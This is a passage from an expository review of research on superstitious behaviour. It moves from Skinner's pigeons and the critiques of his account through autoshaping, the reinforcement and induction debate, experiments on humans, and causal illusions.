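Herrnstein had found that pigeons pecked more slowly when food no longer depended on pecking, but he counted only pecks at the disc, so birds that moved some of their pecks to the wall would have appeared to slow down. Staddon and Simmelhag's comparison also has a weakness, because only two birds experienced both free food and the pecking requirement, and both had free food first.

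### The limits of stimulus substitution

The Pavlovian explanation of what pigeons do when fed at fixed times is stimulus substitution, in which an animal comes to act towards a signal for food as it acts towards the food itself. Pigeons eat by pecking, so they might start pecking when food is nearly due.

Staddon and Simmelhag thought substitution described most of their birds but could not be a complete explanation. Pigeons in Skinner's and other laboratories had kept up acts other than pecking for long periods. Pigeons also pecked a disc that signalled a reduction in electric shock, although nobody had shown that shock makes pigeons peck. Substitution also doesn't explain why the birds aimed at the hopper wall when the only signal was the passage of time. In a case of what animal trainers had called instinctive drift, a chicken that had to stand on a platform for 15 seconds to earn food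 began scratching vigorously at the ground, which chickens do to find food rather than to eat it.

They therefore proposed a looser account, in which the animal enters a state, or mood, when food is due that makes many food-related acts more likely. Its surroundings help determine which acts it performs. A lit disc, for example, encourages pecking. The cage in the free-food experiment had no obvious target, which might be why the birds were slow to start.

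### Variation supplies, reinforcement eliminates

This idea was part of Staddon and Simmelhag's general theory, in which principles of variation generate behaviour and reinforcement only eliminates the acts less closely connected with food. Their provisional list of sources of variation included past experience, exploration, responses typical of the species, stimulus substitution, acts that prepare for an event, and constraints on the order of acts.

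Extinction fits this theory well. When food stops, an animal's behaviour often becomes more varied, as expected if reinforcement had been suppressing other behaviours. The researchers had often seen pigeons return to acts learned in earlier training once the most recently learned act stopped producing food.

Skinner held that fast learning makes a species vulnerable to superstition. Staddon and Simmelhag objected that he was assuming an unrewarded response would generally occur only once. If a bird would perform an act twenty times in a row anyway, food could follow it often enough to affect even a slow learner. A lasting habit may therefore reflect a persistent act rather than fast learning.

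Interim activities needed a separate explanation because they rarely occur close to food. Rats fed at intervals, with water always available, drink far more than they need, mostly just after a meal. Staddon and Simmelhag thought the pigeons' interim activities looked like the same phenomenon in a cage with nothing to drink. They suggested that when food is not due, the animal's hunger is suppressed and its other motives become stronger. A wild animal would then leave to do something else useful, which a caged pigeon can't do.

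The strongest evidence against Skinner is also a problem for Staddon and Simmelhag's theory. Holding the head in the opening was the act most often paired with food, yet it disappeared. Their idea that food eliminates less closely connected acts explains this no better than accidental reinforcement does. They acknowledged that it was unclear why pecking finally became dominant, and suggested that acts used in eating may be especially open to substitution. They also admitted that their claim about elimination was more like a definition than a discovery. An observer sees only that one act comes to predominate, which could happen because food strengthens it or because food eliminates the others. Their records are therefore much better evidence of where pecking came from than of how reinforcement works.

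### Pigeons that hardly pecked

In *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, Timberlake and Lucas tried to explain why the two earlier studies had disagreed. In most of their nine experiments, four pigeons received 40 free meals a day, one every 15 seconds. All the birds were female, and nearly all were White Carneaux, a breed that Staddon and Simmelhag had also used. The chamber was large, 81 by 76 centimetres, and an observer classified the bird's behaviour every three seconds.

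In the first experiment, all four birds behaved in nearly the same way. They often circled away from the hopper after eating, then returned and moved along its wall until the next meal. They bobbed their heads, swung their outstretched necks like pendulums, stepped from side to side, bumped the wall with their breasts and scratched it with their feet, but none of them pecked it. Timberlake and Lucas called all this wall-directed behaviour. It appeared within two days and included elements of most of the acts Skinner had reported as habits of individual birds.

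Hungry pigeons may well wait near the hopper from the beginning, so the similarity of the birds does not by itself refute Skinner. The second experiment is stronger evidence because Timberlake and Lucas first made a different act common. Over three days they trained two birds to peck the wall and two to turn in circles, then switched all four to free food. The observer did not know which act each bird had learned. In every bird the trained act soon declined and wall-directed behaviour took over. If a trained act had been under way at 80 per cent of the first free meals, the reward-inaction rule would give about a 1 in 600 chance that all four birds would lose it.

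The training did have some lasting effect. Birds that had learned to turn moved around more and stood nearly still at the side of the hopper more often. The rapid loss of pecking is hard to reconcile with Herrnstein and Morse's pigeon, which went on pecking a disc through 21 sessions of free food. Timberlake and Lucas suggested that longer training and a lit target make pecking last longer. They also suspected that anyone watching such birds directly would have seen plenty of wall-directed behaviour between the recorded pecks.

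Their third experiment repeated Skinner's test of extinction and retraining, in which his hopping bird had ended up walking. Skinner took that change as a sign that the bird's habits were accidental. In the repeat, after 12 sessions without food, four birds stood motionless for nearly the whole session. When the free meals resumed, all four quickly went back to their earlier wall-directed behaviour.

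### Rewarding and punishing the wall habit

If chance pairings had been maintaining the wall habit, making food depend on the habit should have strengthened it. Timberlake and Lucas tried this in their fourth experiment by delivering food as soon as a bird had spent three seconds close to the hopper. Three of the four birds then spent a slightly smaller share of their time there. They still walked away after each meal, and because meals were now closer together, the walks took up a larger share of the time between them. In another phase, the experimenters kept the feeding rate constant, and the share of time near the hopper showed no consistent change. One bird had already been at the wall nearly all the time, so its share could hardly increase, but that doesn't explain the results for the others.

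In the fifth experiment, four new birds lost a meal if they were close to the hopper at any time after the first three seconds of the interval. All four developed the wall habit anyway. One kept it up despite the lost meals. The other three did it less and instead stood still to one side or circled and bobbed towards the middle of the chamber. Losing meals therefore affected behaviour, but the birds replaced the wall habit with acts that pigeons had already shown on free food, not with new ones. Timberlake and Lucas compared this to moving down a short list of feeding-related acts.

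### When pigeons do peck

Timberlake and Lucas ran three more experiments to look for the missing pecking. Cutting each meal to two seconds, the length Staddon and Simmelhag had used, made no difference. When they switched to White King pigeons, one of the four birds pecked persistently, and it pecked more when food came every 9 seconds than when it came every 15. They then watched four White Carneaux for 50 sessions. Two pecked the wall, one from about the twentieth session and the other from about the forty-fifth, but in only about a fifth of the observations. Both had first spent days bobbing their heads low in front of the wall.

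Longer training and shorter intervals may explain part of the disagreement between the studies. Scoring may explain another part, because a head-bob can look like a peck. Timberlake and Lucas thought that some researchers had counted bobs as pecks, though they did not doubt that real pecking also occurred.

For the ninth experiment they moved the hopper to the middle of the floor, a more natural place for a pigeon to find food. Two of the four birds walked around the centre with their heads towards the floor, much as pigeons search for scattered grain. The other two still did some stepping and bobbing towards a side wall, though no wall held any food.

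### Food search as the source of the behaviour

Timberlake and Lucas concluded that frequent meals, together with the bird's surroundings, trigger ready-made parts of pigeons' food-seeking behavior. This account is broader than stimulus substitution, which covers only what a bird does to food it has found. Pigeons also do many other things related to feeding, from approaching other feeding birds to brushing aside ground cover. If Timberlake and Lucas are right, a pigeon should search when the next meal is some time away and shift to acts closer to eating as the meal becomes due.

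This explanation differs from the earlier one on circling. Staddon and Simmelhag considered it an interim activity unrelated to food. Timberlake and Lucas pointed out that pigeons feed on patches of seed, and commonly eat a little, move on and keep searching. On their account, circling away from a hopper is the same search in a confined space. They cited other experiments in which pigeons received water at intervals. Those birds stayed near the source, as the explanation would predict, since water isn't usually found in small scattered portions.

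The explanation is least secure for wall-directed behaviour, which Timberlake and Lucas saw most often. They could not say with confidence what it is for. Parts of it, including the bumping, bobbing and slightly raised wings, resemble the way young pigeons beg for food, but they left the question to further research. Without an independent list of what counts as food search, researchers risk adding any common act after seeing it.

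Fernandez and Timberlake (2020), in *Superstition revisited*, compared male and female pigeons on free food at fixed times, then tested roller pigeons, ring-necked doves and bantam chickens. The comparison of the sexes supported the disparity between the patterns in earlier studies, so sex may partly explain why laboratories got different results. In all four experiments, the birds showed foraging behaviour typical of their species rather than the individual habits that Skinner's account requires. The earlier findings are therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one breed, although Timberlake worked on both studies, so the second is not a fully independent check.

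### What Skinner may have seen

Skinner's hopping bird was evidently making a terminal response, since it began hopping some time after eating and continued until food came. His other birds are harder to classify. Staddon and Simmelhag found that interim activities were often more striking than terminal responses, especially early in training, when their birds might jump in the air or flap vigorously. The circling that Timberlake and Lucas saw occurred mostly soon after a meal. If Skinner's turning bird also turned then, food seldom followed closely enough to have strengthened the turning by accident.

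The form of a behaviour does not show when it occurred between feedings. Staddon and Simmelhag classed side-stepping along the hopper wall, sometimes with hopping, as an interim activity, but Skinner's bird hopped up to the moment of feeding. Timberlake and Lucas saw much the same stepping at the end of the interval and considered the distinction between interim and terminal behaviour too rigid.

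Whether pigeons behave alike also depends on how finely an observer classifies their behaviour. Timberlake and Lucas acknowledged that their birds had recognisable individual styles. Some scratched more, and others swung their necks more or bobbed harder. Skinner might have called these different habits, but Timberlake and Lucas counted them as a single category. Their observers agreed on more than 90 per cent of classifications, but observers can agree on a broad category without recording the differences within it. Simmelhag did all the scoring in the earlier study, so there is no comparable figure. Cage size may matter too. In a small cage, movements aimed at the hopper wall could look undirected, and nobody knows how big Skinner's cage was.

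Both studies typically used groups of four birds, too few to show how common a given pattern is among pigeons in general. Both also describe settled behaviour in much more detail than its beginnings. Timberlake and Lucas plotted the early days in blocks of two sessions, or 80 meals, but the coincidences that matter most to Skinner's explanation would come in the first few meals. They had the impression that behaviour varied more at first and then settled into the common pattern. They would expect the opposite if chance pairings were gradually making the birds behave differently from one another, but a brief superstition could still have come and gone within the first session.

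## Does a chance pairing strengthen behaviour?

Pigeons may peck between feedings because food has accidentally strengthened the pecking, or because the approach of feeding time triggers it. Observation alone cannot fully settle which explanation is right, but experimenters can separate them by breaking the usual connection between pecking and food, for example by ensuring that food never follows a peck.

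### Pecks that cancel food

Brown and Jenkins (1968), in *Auto-shaping of the pigeon's key-peck*, briefly lit a disc and then gave a hungry pigeon food, whether or not it had pecked the disc. Experimenters normally taught pigeons to peck by rewarding closer and closer approximations to the act, a method called shaping. These birds began pecking without shaping, an effect psychologists call autoshaping. Lewon and Domjan (2026), in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, report that 68 of 70 birds pecked the disc at some point in 160 trials, most for the first time between the 20th and the 40th. Birds in the comparison groups, including one that got food before the light, did not reliably peck.

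Food can strengthen a peck only after the bird has pecked, so accidental reinforcement of pecking cannot explain the first peck. A defender of Skinner could reply that food first strengthened looking at the disc, then walking up to it, and that a bird standing at a disc will eventually touch it. This reply is plausible, since Wessells (1974), in *An Experimental Analysis of Some Behavior-Environment Interactions in Autoshaping with Pigeons*, found that birds learn to look at the disc and approach it as well as peck it.

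Williams and Williams (1969) made that reply much harder to defend. They used omission training, in which the act under study cancels the reward. A disc lit up for six seconds, and grain followed only if the bird had not pecked the disc. Lewon and Domjan report that all ten birds trained this way from the start began to peck anyway, and nine of them persisted. Other birds, which had first received food for pecking, slowed only slightly when pecks began to cancel the food, and continued for more than 1,000 trials.

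Under the reward-inaction rule, pecking could not have increased in this experiment. A peck was never followed by food on the same trial, and food that came after anything else would have made pecking less likely. Food could still have strengthened approaching the disc on trials when the bird stopped short of it. But the birds would still have had to keep going from approaching to pecking, even though they lost a meal each time. Earlier, a dog named Vicki had similarly kept salivating for 800 trials in which salivating cancelled her food.

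The form of the peck also depends on the reward. In experiments that Wessells describes, Jenkins and Moore paired a light with food for hungry pigeons and with water for thirsty ones. The hungry birds gave the disc short, forceful pecks, often with the beak wide open. The thirsty birds pecked more slowly and gently, and made licking and swallowing movements. Either kind of peck would have been followed by the reward, so chance pairings do not explain the difference. Similarly, when a lever slides into the cage before a reward, rats lick and gnaw it if the reward is food, but mostly sniff and paw it if the reward is electrical stimulation of the brain.

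Gamzu and Williams tested whether pigeons would learn to peck simply because a light and food occurred close together. In one condition, food had a 3 per cent chance of arriving in any second, whether or not the disc was lit. Food therefore came during roughly every fourth light, but the light did not make food any more likely. In the other condition, food came just as often during the light and never without it. Pigeons learned to peck only in the second condition. When birds that were already pecking moved to the first condition, their pecking soon collapsed, even though they pecked often at first and food still followed many of those pecks.

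That collapse is hard to reconcile with accidental reinforcement, but other habits may have contributed to it. When Wessells repeated the procedure with some changes, three of four birds developed other stereotyped acts while the light was unrelated to food. Variants of those acts persisted when the light later signalled food, and these birds pecked little. Accidental reinforcement could have produced the acts, which would have displaced the pecking. Wessells tested this competition directly in a further experiment and got mixed results.

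Autoshaping depends on a light that comes on before food, whereas the only such signal in Skinner's cage was the passage of time. Autoshaping experiments show that pigeons will peck without any reinforcement of pecking, even accidental, but they do not rule out that a chance pairing affects other acts.

### Acts that food barely trains

Keller and Marian Breland, animal trainers who had worked with Skinner, found that food could also bring out unwanted acts in animals they had already trained. They called this instinctive drift in 1961. *The Science and Social Validity of Companion Animal Welfare* retells an example in which raccoons that had to handle coins for food began treating the coins as if they were washing food. The washing earned nothing and interfered with the task. Food eventually followed some of the washing, once a raccoon had finished the task, but it followed the trained act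 sooner. If only the delay before food mattered, the raccoons should have kept to the trained act.

In her 1975 experiments, Sara Shettleworth gave each hungry golden hamster food for one particular act, and used different acts for different animals. Food made digging, scrabbling at the wall and rearing up much more common, but barely increased face-washing, scratching or scent-marking. Before any of these acts had earned them food, hungry hamsters expecting it tended to dig, scrabble and rear more, and wash their faces less. An observer could therefore have predicted roughly which acts food would strengthen.

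In Shettleworth's experiments, the food depended on the act. If a dependable reward hardly increases face-washing, an occasional accidental one is unlikely to turn it into a ritual.

Unequal trainability also changes what the reward-inaction rule predicts. The rule leaves a group's average behaviour unchanged only if every act has the same learning rate. Suppose a hamster is scrabbling at 20 per cent of free feedings and washing its face at the other 80 per cent, with a learning rate of 0.2 for scrabbling and 0.02 for washing. These figures are invented. Food during scrabbling raises its probability from 0.20 to 0.36, while food during washing lowers it only to 0.196. The average is then

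0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.196 = 0.229

In general, if p is the probability of scrabbling and the learning rates are a₁ for scrabbling and a₂ for washing, p changes by an average of p(1 − p)(a₁ − a₂) at each feeding. Free food therefore shifts the group towards the act with the higher learning rate, even though neither act affects the food.

This gives Skinner's account a way to explain why birds often end up behaving alike. Chance pairings could strengthen the birds' behaviour, while their nature determined which act was strengthened most. But it doesn't explain why Staddon and Simmelhag's pigeons stopped holding their heads in the food opening and began to peck, because food cannot strengthen even a highly trainable act until the animal performs it at about the right moment.

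### Acts earned first and then fed for free

Allen Neuringer's 1970 experiment is some of the best evidence for Skinner's view. He gave inexperienced pigeons food for each of their first three pecks at a disc, then fed them regardless of what they did. They were still pecking after 50 sessions. FORRT's *Superstitious Key Pecking After Three Peck-Produced Reinforcements*, an entry in a replication database, lists a successful repeat from 1989 in which the free food came at irregular intervals.

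With a learning rate of 0.2, three rewards would raise the probability of a previously rare act to about 0.49 (1 − 0.8³). Under the reward-inaction rule, about half of the birds rewarded this way would later lose the act. With a learning rate of 0.5, the probability would rise to about 0.88, and most birds would keep the act. Lasting pecking therefore suggests either that pigeons learn very quickly at first or that something else encourages them to peck.

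Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response-independent schedules*, suspect that autoshaping was involved in several of these experiments, including Neuringer's, because lights on the disc or overhead could have become signals for food and produced pecking. The same objection applies to Herrnstein and Morse's trained bird and to Morse and Skinner's blue light.

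Ingvarsson and Fernandez also note that pecking often fell, sometimes almost to zero, when experimenters stopped requiring it. In *Effects of prior response-contingent reinforcement on superstitious behavior*, Eldridge, Pear and colleagues (1988) give a description more favourable to Skinner, in which responding typically continued at a reduced level. Both descriptions include a decline, but the reward-inaction rule predicts none in the group average if the acts are equally trainable.

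Eldridge and colleagues added a control by observing three pigeons on free food before training them. A computer tracked each bird's head by video. When food came every 15 seconds, all three birds moved back and forth near the feeder wall, much like Timberlake and Lucas's birds. The experimenters then chose an act they had not seen in any of the birds, raising the head into an invisible sphere three centimetres wide near the back of the chamber. They shaped this act, required it for food at 15-second intervals, and finally made the food free again.

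At that point, raising the head was the act closest to food, so chance pairings should have kept it there. It lasted for one or two sessions of 60 meals each before the birds abruptly returned to the feeder wall. They alternated between the two patterns for a while, then combined them, moving towards the old target after each meal and returning to the wall before the next. Two birds did this consistently and the third less so. The trained behaviour was still present after 20 to 33 sessions of free food, but it had moved to the start of the interval, furthest from the next meal.

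Eldridge and colleagues thought the birds might have acquired an accidental chain. In a chain, food strengthens the last act and, through it, the acts that lead up to it. When the experimenters stopped the food, the birds at first performed the whole sequence, but it then broke into separate pieces, as deliberately trained chains do.

They also noticed that a bird already at the wall when the free food arrived reached it sooner and could eat more, because the hopper was available for only five seconds, as in Skinner's experiment. Skinner's birds therefore also benefited from being near the hopper at the right time, although not from any particular movement there. This could help to explain, without appealing to coincidence, why so many birds finish the interval beside the hopper.

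Therapists sometimes give free rewards, such as attention, breaks or food, on a timetable to people who injure themselves or disrupt lessons. If chance pairings had a strong effect, this should often strengthen the behaviour the therapist wants to reduce. Ingvarsson and Fernandez report that the treatment usually reduces it, and that accidental strengthening seems to be rare and short-lived. These results don't rule out a small effect of chance pairings, because getting plenty of attention may also make people less inclined to seek more, which could outweigh that effect.

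### Whether pigeons can tell what they caused

In 1978, the psychologist Peter Killeen found that pigeons could usually tell whether their own peck had turned off a light, an ability that Skinner's explanation can seem to rule out. A pigeon pecked a lit disc in the middle of a panel. Sometimes a peck turned the light off, and sometimes the light went off regardless of the pecking. Two side discs then lit up. Pecking the right one earned food if the bird's peck had turned off the light, and pecking the left one earned food if it had not. The pigeons chose correctly 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

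Killeen used signal-detection theory to separate two reasons for a wrong answer. The bird may be unable to tell the two kinds of event apart, or it may be able to but be biased towards one answer. Killeen could change the bias by changing the size of the rewards. When a correct "I did it" brought more food, the pigeons gave that answer more often. They also gave it more often when the light went off soon after a peck. This is sensible because a long gap is good evidence that the peck was not the cause.

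A well-informed bird might still claim too much credit if correct claims bring more food than correct denials. Suppose the timing indicates a 30 per cent chance that its peck turned off the light. If a correct "I did it" brings three units of food and a correct "I didn't" brings one, claiming credit yields 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 units on average and denying it yields 0.7. The bird gets more food by claiming credit, even though it is probably wrong. Killeen concluded that superstition comes from biases like this rather than from an inability to detect causes. A hungry pigeon loses little by repeating a useless hop, but would lose a meal if it stopped a hop that produced food.

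In 2023, Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe, in *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?*, repeated the test with six pigeons and three outcomes: the light going off, three seconds of food, and three seconds of darkness. They used one number for accuracy and another for bias:

log d = ½ log₁₀ [(right ÷ wrong when the bird caused it) × (right ÷ wrong when it did not)]

log b = ½ log₁₀ [("I did it" ÷ "I didn't" when the bird caused it) × (the same ratio when it did not)]

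A bird that answers at random and without bias scores zero on both log d and log b. If a bird is right on 90 per cent of the trials in which it was the cause and 80 per cent of the trials in which it was not, log d is ½ log₁₀(9 × 4), or 0.78, and log b is ½ log₁₀(9 × 0.25), or 0.18. This bird distinguishes the two kinds of trial well but is slightly biased towards answering that it was the cause.

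The pigeons were fairly accurate when the light simply went off, less accurate after darkness, and close to chance after food. Extra training improved accuracy slightly but did not close the gap. This is a problem for Killeen's conclusion, because food was the outcome in Skinner's experiment. However, the birds were not biased towards reporting that they had caused the food. All six favoured the right-hand disc, which meant "I did it" for three and "I didn't" for the other three.

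The birds may have scored poorly after food because they forgot. They had to answer after three seconds of eating, and Gomes-Ng and colleagues suggest that eating either disrupts memory or turns the bird away from the disc it was about to choose. In an earlier experiment by Killeen and Smith, accuracy fell as meals became longer.

Neither experiment directly measures whether food strengthens the act before it. A pigeon might recognise that its hop did not bring the food and still be more likely to hop next time, or it might be unable to tell and still form no habit. The results do remove one argument for accidental reinforcement, that a pigeon cannot tell when an outcome is independent of its behaviour.

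### Delayed reinforcement or induction

Skinner never gave up his original claim. In a passage from *Upon Further Reflection* quoted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, he wrote that he was "quite sure of my original observation", which he had often repeated as a lecture demonstration by feeding a hungry pigeon every twenty seconds until a ritual appeared. In another passage, according to the foundation, he called the effect of an accidental reinforcer some of the best evidence for the power of operant conditioning, and suggested that this might be why Staddon and Simmelhag and others had challenged it. His critics also saw pigeons develop rituals but disputed his explanation, which a lecture demonstration without a comparison group cannot test.

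Killeen and the psychologist Ricardo Pellón offered a more substantial defence in *Adjunctive Behaviors Are Operants* (2013). Adjunctive behaviour is another name for interim activities, such as the heavy drinking of rats fed at intervals. *Making Animals Alcoholic* recounts that John Falk, who discovered this drinking, rejected accidental reinforcement as its cause because the rats drank just after food rather than just before it. Killeen and Pellón replied that food can strengthen an act that happened some time earlier, and that the longest delay at which this works varies from act to act.

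Suppose, again with invented figures, that the strengthening effect of food halves with every 2 seconds of delay for pecking but with every 10 seconds for drinking. If each act moves from 1 second before food to 11 seconds before it, drinking loses half of its reinforcement and pecking loses about 97 per cent. If the two acts compete for time, pecking will tend to occur at the end of the interval and drinking at the beginning, while food reinforces both. Interim activities would then be operant behaviour, and their distance from the next meal would no longer be evidence against Skinner's account.

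Pellón's later work provides some evidence for this. *Dynamic Interactions between Induction and Reinforcement in the Organization of Behavior* describes rats that both licked a water spout and pressed a lever between meals. Removing the lever temporarily reduced licking. If the two acts were merely competing for time, licking should have increased. Earlier responses in a trained chain also decrease when an experimenter removes the last one, and the result resembles what Eldridge and colleagues saw in their pigeons. The reduction would be hard to explain if food simply made rats thirsty or restless. Besides reinforcement, Pellón gives food a role in bringing behaviour out.

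William Baum, by contrast, called the concept of reinforcement "at least incomplete and almost certainly incorrect" in *Rethinking Reinforcement* (2012). In his account, events that matter for survival and reproduction, such as food, injury or a potential mate, induce activities related to them, because natural selection favoured animals that responded this way. Food makes a pigeon spend more time on food-related activities, which need not come immediately before or after a meal. Things that regularly accompany food come to have the same effect.

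Baum's account easily explains the findings that are hardest for Skinner's account to explain. If a light that signals food induces pecking, it will do so even in omission training, where pecking cancels the food. Food and water should induce different kinds of peck, raccoons should wash objects associated with food, and food should increase a hamster's digging more than its face-washing. A theory based on strengthening, whether immediate or delayed, needs extra assumptions to explain most of these results, and omission training is especially difficult for it to explain.

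Trained acts that outlast their usefulness are harder for Baum to explain. According to *Behavior, Process, and Evolution in the Multiscale Molar Paradigm*, food also comes to induce trained acts that produce it, such as lever-pressing, so Neuringer's three earned meals could have been enough for later meals to induce pecking. But an act's correlation with food disappears once food arrives whatever the animal does, so the correlation's effect on behaviour should eventually disappear too. Baum would need to specify how quickly this happens and explain why the birds in Eldridge and colleagues' experiment visited the old target after eating and not before. Without such details, one can describe almost any act as induced once it has persisted.

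*Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment* reports a recent experiment in which researchers activated cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, immediately after a mouse performed a chosen action. The mouse then did more of that action. At first it also did more of other, similar actions, but its behaviour became more specific with further pairings. When the researchers chose a second, quite different action, that one increased and the first fell back to its original level. The experiment used no food that could have prompted food-seeking, so closeness in time to the dopamine seems to have strengthened the actions.

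This makes it plausible that a single coincidence can have some effect, and that the effect may extend to similar movements. The experiment does not show that the effect would last. The second action remained common only while stimulation kept following it. When the researchers gave the same amount of stimulation at random times, the learning did not last, and it returned only when they restored the pairing.

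## People under random reward: routines and mistaken causes

People also form routines when rewards do not depend on what they do. Unlike pigeons, people come to the laboratory with ideas about what buttons are for and what experimenters want, follow instructions, and can think of a rule and act on it. A useless routine may therefore come from a chance pairing of act and reward, or from a theory the person would have tried anyway.

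### Useless presses between useful ones

In the earliest of these experiments, the rewards depended on what the participants did. Bruner and Revusky (1961), in *Collateral behavior in humans*, gave each of four participants four telegraph keys. Pressing one key earned money, but only if the participant waited about eight seconds between presses. All four filled the wait by pressing the other keys, which did nothing.

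The presses on the other keys helped only by taking up time. Someone who always runs through the same pattern on those keys before returning to the working one will wait about the right length of time without counting. This routine makes money more likely than pressing the working key again at once would, but no more likely than sitting still for eight seconds would. Whether ΔP is zero therefore depends on what the person would otherwise have done, so it is not obvious that the routine was a superstition.

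In *Experimental control of superstitious responding in humans*, Catania and Cutts (1963) gave participants two buttons. Rewards became available on one button at unpredictable times, every 30 seconds on average, and the next press collected the reward. The other button never produced a reward. Most participants still pressed both, according to Ingvarsson and Fernandez. Catania and Cutts attributed the useless presses to contiguity, meaning that a rewarded press on the first button often came soon after a press on the second.

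The schedule makes such coincidences more common than one might expect. Suppose rewards become available at random moments. A participant who presses the working button again after one second has about a 3 per cent chance of finding a new reward, while one who spends ten seconds on the useless button before returning has a 28 per cent chance. Leaving and coming back does yield more rewards per press, but only because more time has passed.

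Catania and Cutts then added a changeover delay, so that a press on the working button could not produce a reward until some time after the last press on the useless one. The useless presses decreased or stopped. This is some of the better evidence for accidental reinforcement in people, because the participants and buttons were the same as before, but the useless presses were now separated in time from the rewards. However, each useless press now also postponed the next possible reward. ΔP for those presses therefore fell from about zero to below zero, and a participant who noticed the postponement would have stopped for that reason. Some other participants, who had the delay from the start, still developed more complicated superstitions.

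### Points and marbles delivered by a clock

*Superstitious behavior in humans* (Ono, 1987) came closer to Skinner's procedure. Twenty undergraduates each sat in a booth with three large levers, coloured signals and a counter. A clock added a point to the counter every 30 or 60 seconds, at regular intervals for some students and irregular ones for others. A red lamp and a short buzz marked each point. Neither the levers nor the colours had any consistent connection with the points. Ono did not ask the students to do anything in particular.

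Three of the 20 participants developed persistent superstitious behaviour. One repeatedly gave a lever a few short pulls and then a long one. Another responded differently depending on the coloured signals, as Morse and Skinner's pigeons had done with the blue light. The third touched many things in the booth. She received a point as she jumped down from the table, and later another as she jumped and touched the ceiling with a slipper in her hand. She kept jumping to touch the ceiling and stopped about 25 minutes into the session, perhaps because she was tired.

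Her behaviour changed much as Skinner's account would predict, with points apparently reinforcing each new version of the act. It also looks like a search. A student who assumes that something in the booth must produce points will try one object after another and repeat whatever seemed to work. Reinforcement and hypothesis-testing would produce nearly the same sequence, so we cannot tell them apart from a record of her movements.

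Most of the students showed no consistent superstitious behaviour. Ono concluded that rewards that do not depend on behaviour can still affect people and can sometimes, though not reliably, shape stable routines. With only 20 students, the true proportion of people who would form a routine in that booth could plausibly be from 3 to 38 per cent. Under the reward-inaction rule, however, every learner eventually settles on one act. Either most of Ono's students learned too slowly from the points to settle on one in the time they had, or they had some way of dropping an act that did not seem to matter.

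The proportion was higher among children. Wagner and Morris (1980), in *Acquisition of Superstitious Behavior with Children*, let 12 preschool children collect marbles from a mechanical clown and trade them for toys. The clown dispensed a marble every 15 seconds to six children and every 30 seconds to the other six, whatever they did. The interval length made no difference. One third to one half of the children seemed to acquire superstitious behaviour, such as touching the clown or making faces at it. Another four favoured some acts that Wagner and Morris could not clearly call superstitious, and three did very little of any one thing.

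Excluding those last two groups leaves five clear cases out of 12. In their 1987 journal article, Wagner and Morris put the proportion at more than half, so the count depends partly on how observers classify the doubtful cases. Five out of 12 is also not reliably different from Ono's three out of 20. If children and students were equally prone to superstition, samples of this size would differ at least this much about one time in nine.

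Many four-year-olds would touch a clown that hands out marbles, and some would make faces at it, without being rewarded for either. The marbles may have made a child repeat one of these acts more than the others, but the child could have started doing it without them.

### How far instructions explain the activity

In other experiments, participants were told they could influence the outcome. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe work by Aeschleman and colleagues, who told some people to keep the word "good" on a computer screen and others to stop the word "bad" from appearing. Nothing the participants did affected when the words appeared. In one experiment the words came every 6 seconds or every 6 minutes, and in another every 15 seconds or never. The people who were told to prevent "bad" and saw it rarely or never were the most confident that they had found a method that worked.

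Aeschleman and colleagues concluded that superstition is most likely when people try to avoid something unpleasant that seldom happens. Reinforcement explains little about the group that never saw the word, because no act ever removed it. The instruction led them to think the word would appear unless they stopped it, so everything they tried seemed to work. The researchers also measured what people said about their control, but people can report a method without having settled into a routine.

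Ingvarsson and Fernandez make a broader objection. People have a long history of following rules, including ones they make up themselves, so a participant may notice one coincidence, form a rule about it and then follow the rule. For this reason they find no convincing evidence of adventitious reinforcement in the human experiments. Instructions explain less of the behavior in Ono's experiment, because he hadn't told the students to use the levers, although placing a lever next to a points counter suggests fairly strongly that they should. Instructions also don't explain why adding a delay reduced the useless presses in Catania and Cutts's experiment, though having to wait might.

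Routines differ from beliefs, and psychologists have much more evidence about beliefs. An illusion of causality is the mistaken belief that one event causes another when the two are unrelated. Psychologists call it an illusion of control when the supposed cause is the person's own action.

### When the outcome is common and the act is frequent

The standard experiment compares people's judgements with ΔP, the probability of the outcome with the action minus its probability without it. Suppose someone with frequent headaches records for 100 days whether she took an ineffective herbal tablet and whether her headache cleared up within an hour. The table shows what she would record on average, depending on how often she takes the tablet and how often headaches clear up by themselves.

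| Situation | Tablet, relief | Tablet, no relief | No tablet, relief | No tablet, no relief | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often takes it, relief common | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Often takes it, relief rare | 16 | 64 | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| Seldom takes it, relief common | 16 | 4 | 64 | 16 | 0 |
| Seldom takes it, relief rare | 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 | 0 |

In the top row, relief follows 64 of 80 tablets and occurs on 16 of 20 days without one. Both proportions are 0.8, so ΔP is zero, as it is in every row. But the number of days with both a tablet and relief rises from 4 in the bottom row to 64 in the top one. A person who judges the tablet by its successes will be most impressed by it in the top row.

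People tend to overestimate their control over outcomes that happen often. *On the interchangeability of presentation order for cause and effect* describes an early experiment in which participants chose 40 times whether to press a button, then judged how much pressing it controlled a light. Even when pressing made no difference, they judged the connection stronger if the light came on often. *Causal illusions in children when the outcome is frequent* reports the same bias in children aged six to eight.

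Real headaches can get partly better, so Chow, Colagiuri and Livesey (2019), in *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory*, showed participants recoveries on a scale from 0 to 100. People still gave a useless treatment more credit when recoveries were generally high, even when many fell near the middle of the scale. This may help explain why ineffective treatments remain popular for illnesses that usually clear up on their own.

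Causal illusions also grow stronger when the supposed cause occurs more often. *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions* summarises experiments in which a useless remedy seemed more effective the more often patients received it, especially when many patients recovered. Illusions are therefore strongest when the act and the outcome are both common, as in the situation at the top of the table.

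### The missing comparison

Someone who takes the tablet for every headache can't estimate the second probability in ΔP, because she never leaves a headache untreated. A football fan who watches every match from a lucky armchair has the same problem. If the team wins 80 per cent of its matches, she doesn't know how often it would win if she sat elsewhere.

Acting almost every time is nearly as bad. If she sits elsewhere for 5 matches out of 100, the team will win three or fewer of those five about 26 per cent of the time by chance, and the armchair will appear to raise the team's win rate by 20 percentage points or more. But the team will win all five 33 per cent of the time, and the armchair will seem to bring bad luck. Having too few comparisons can push her estimate in either direction, so something else must bias people towards believing in the armchair.

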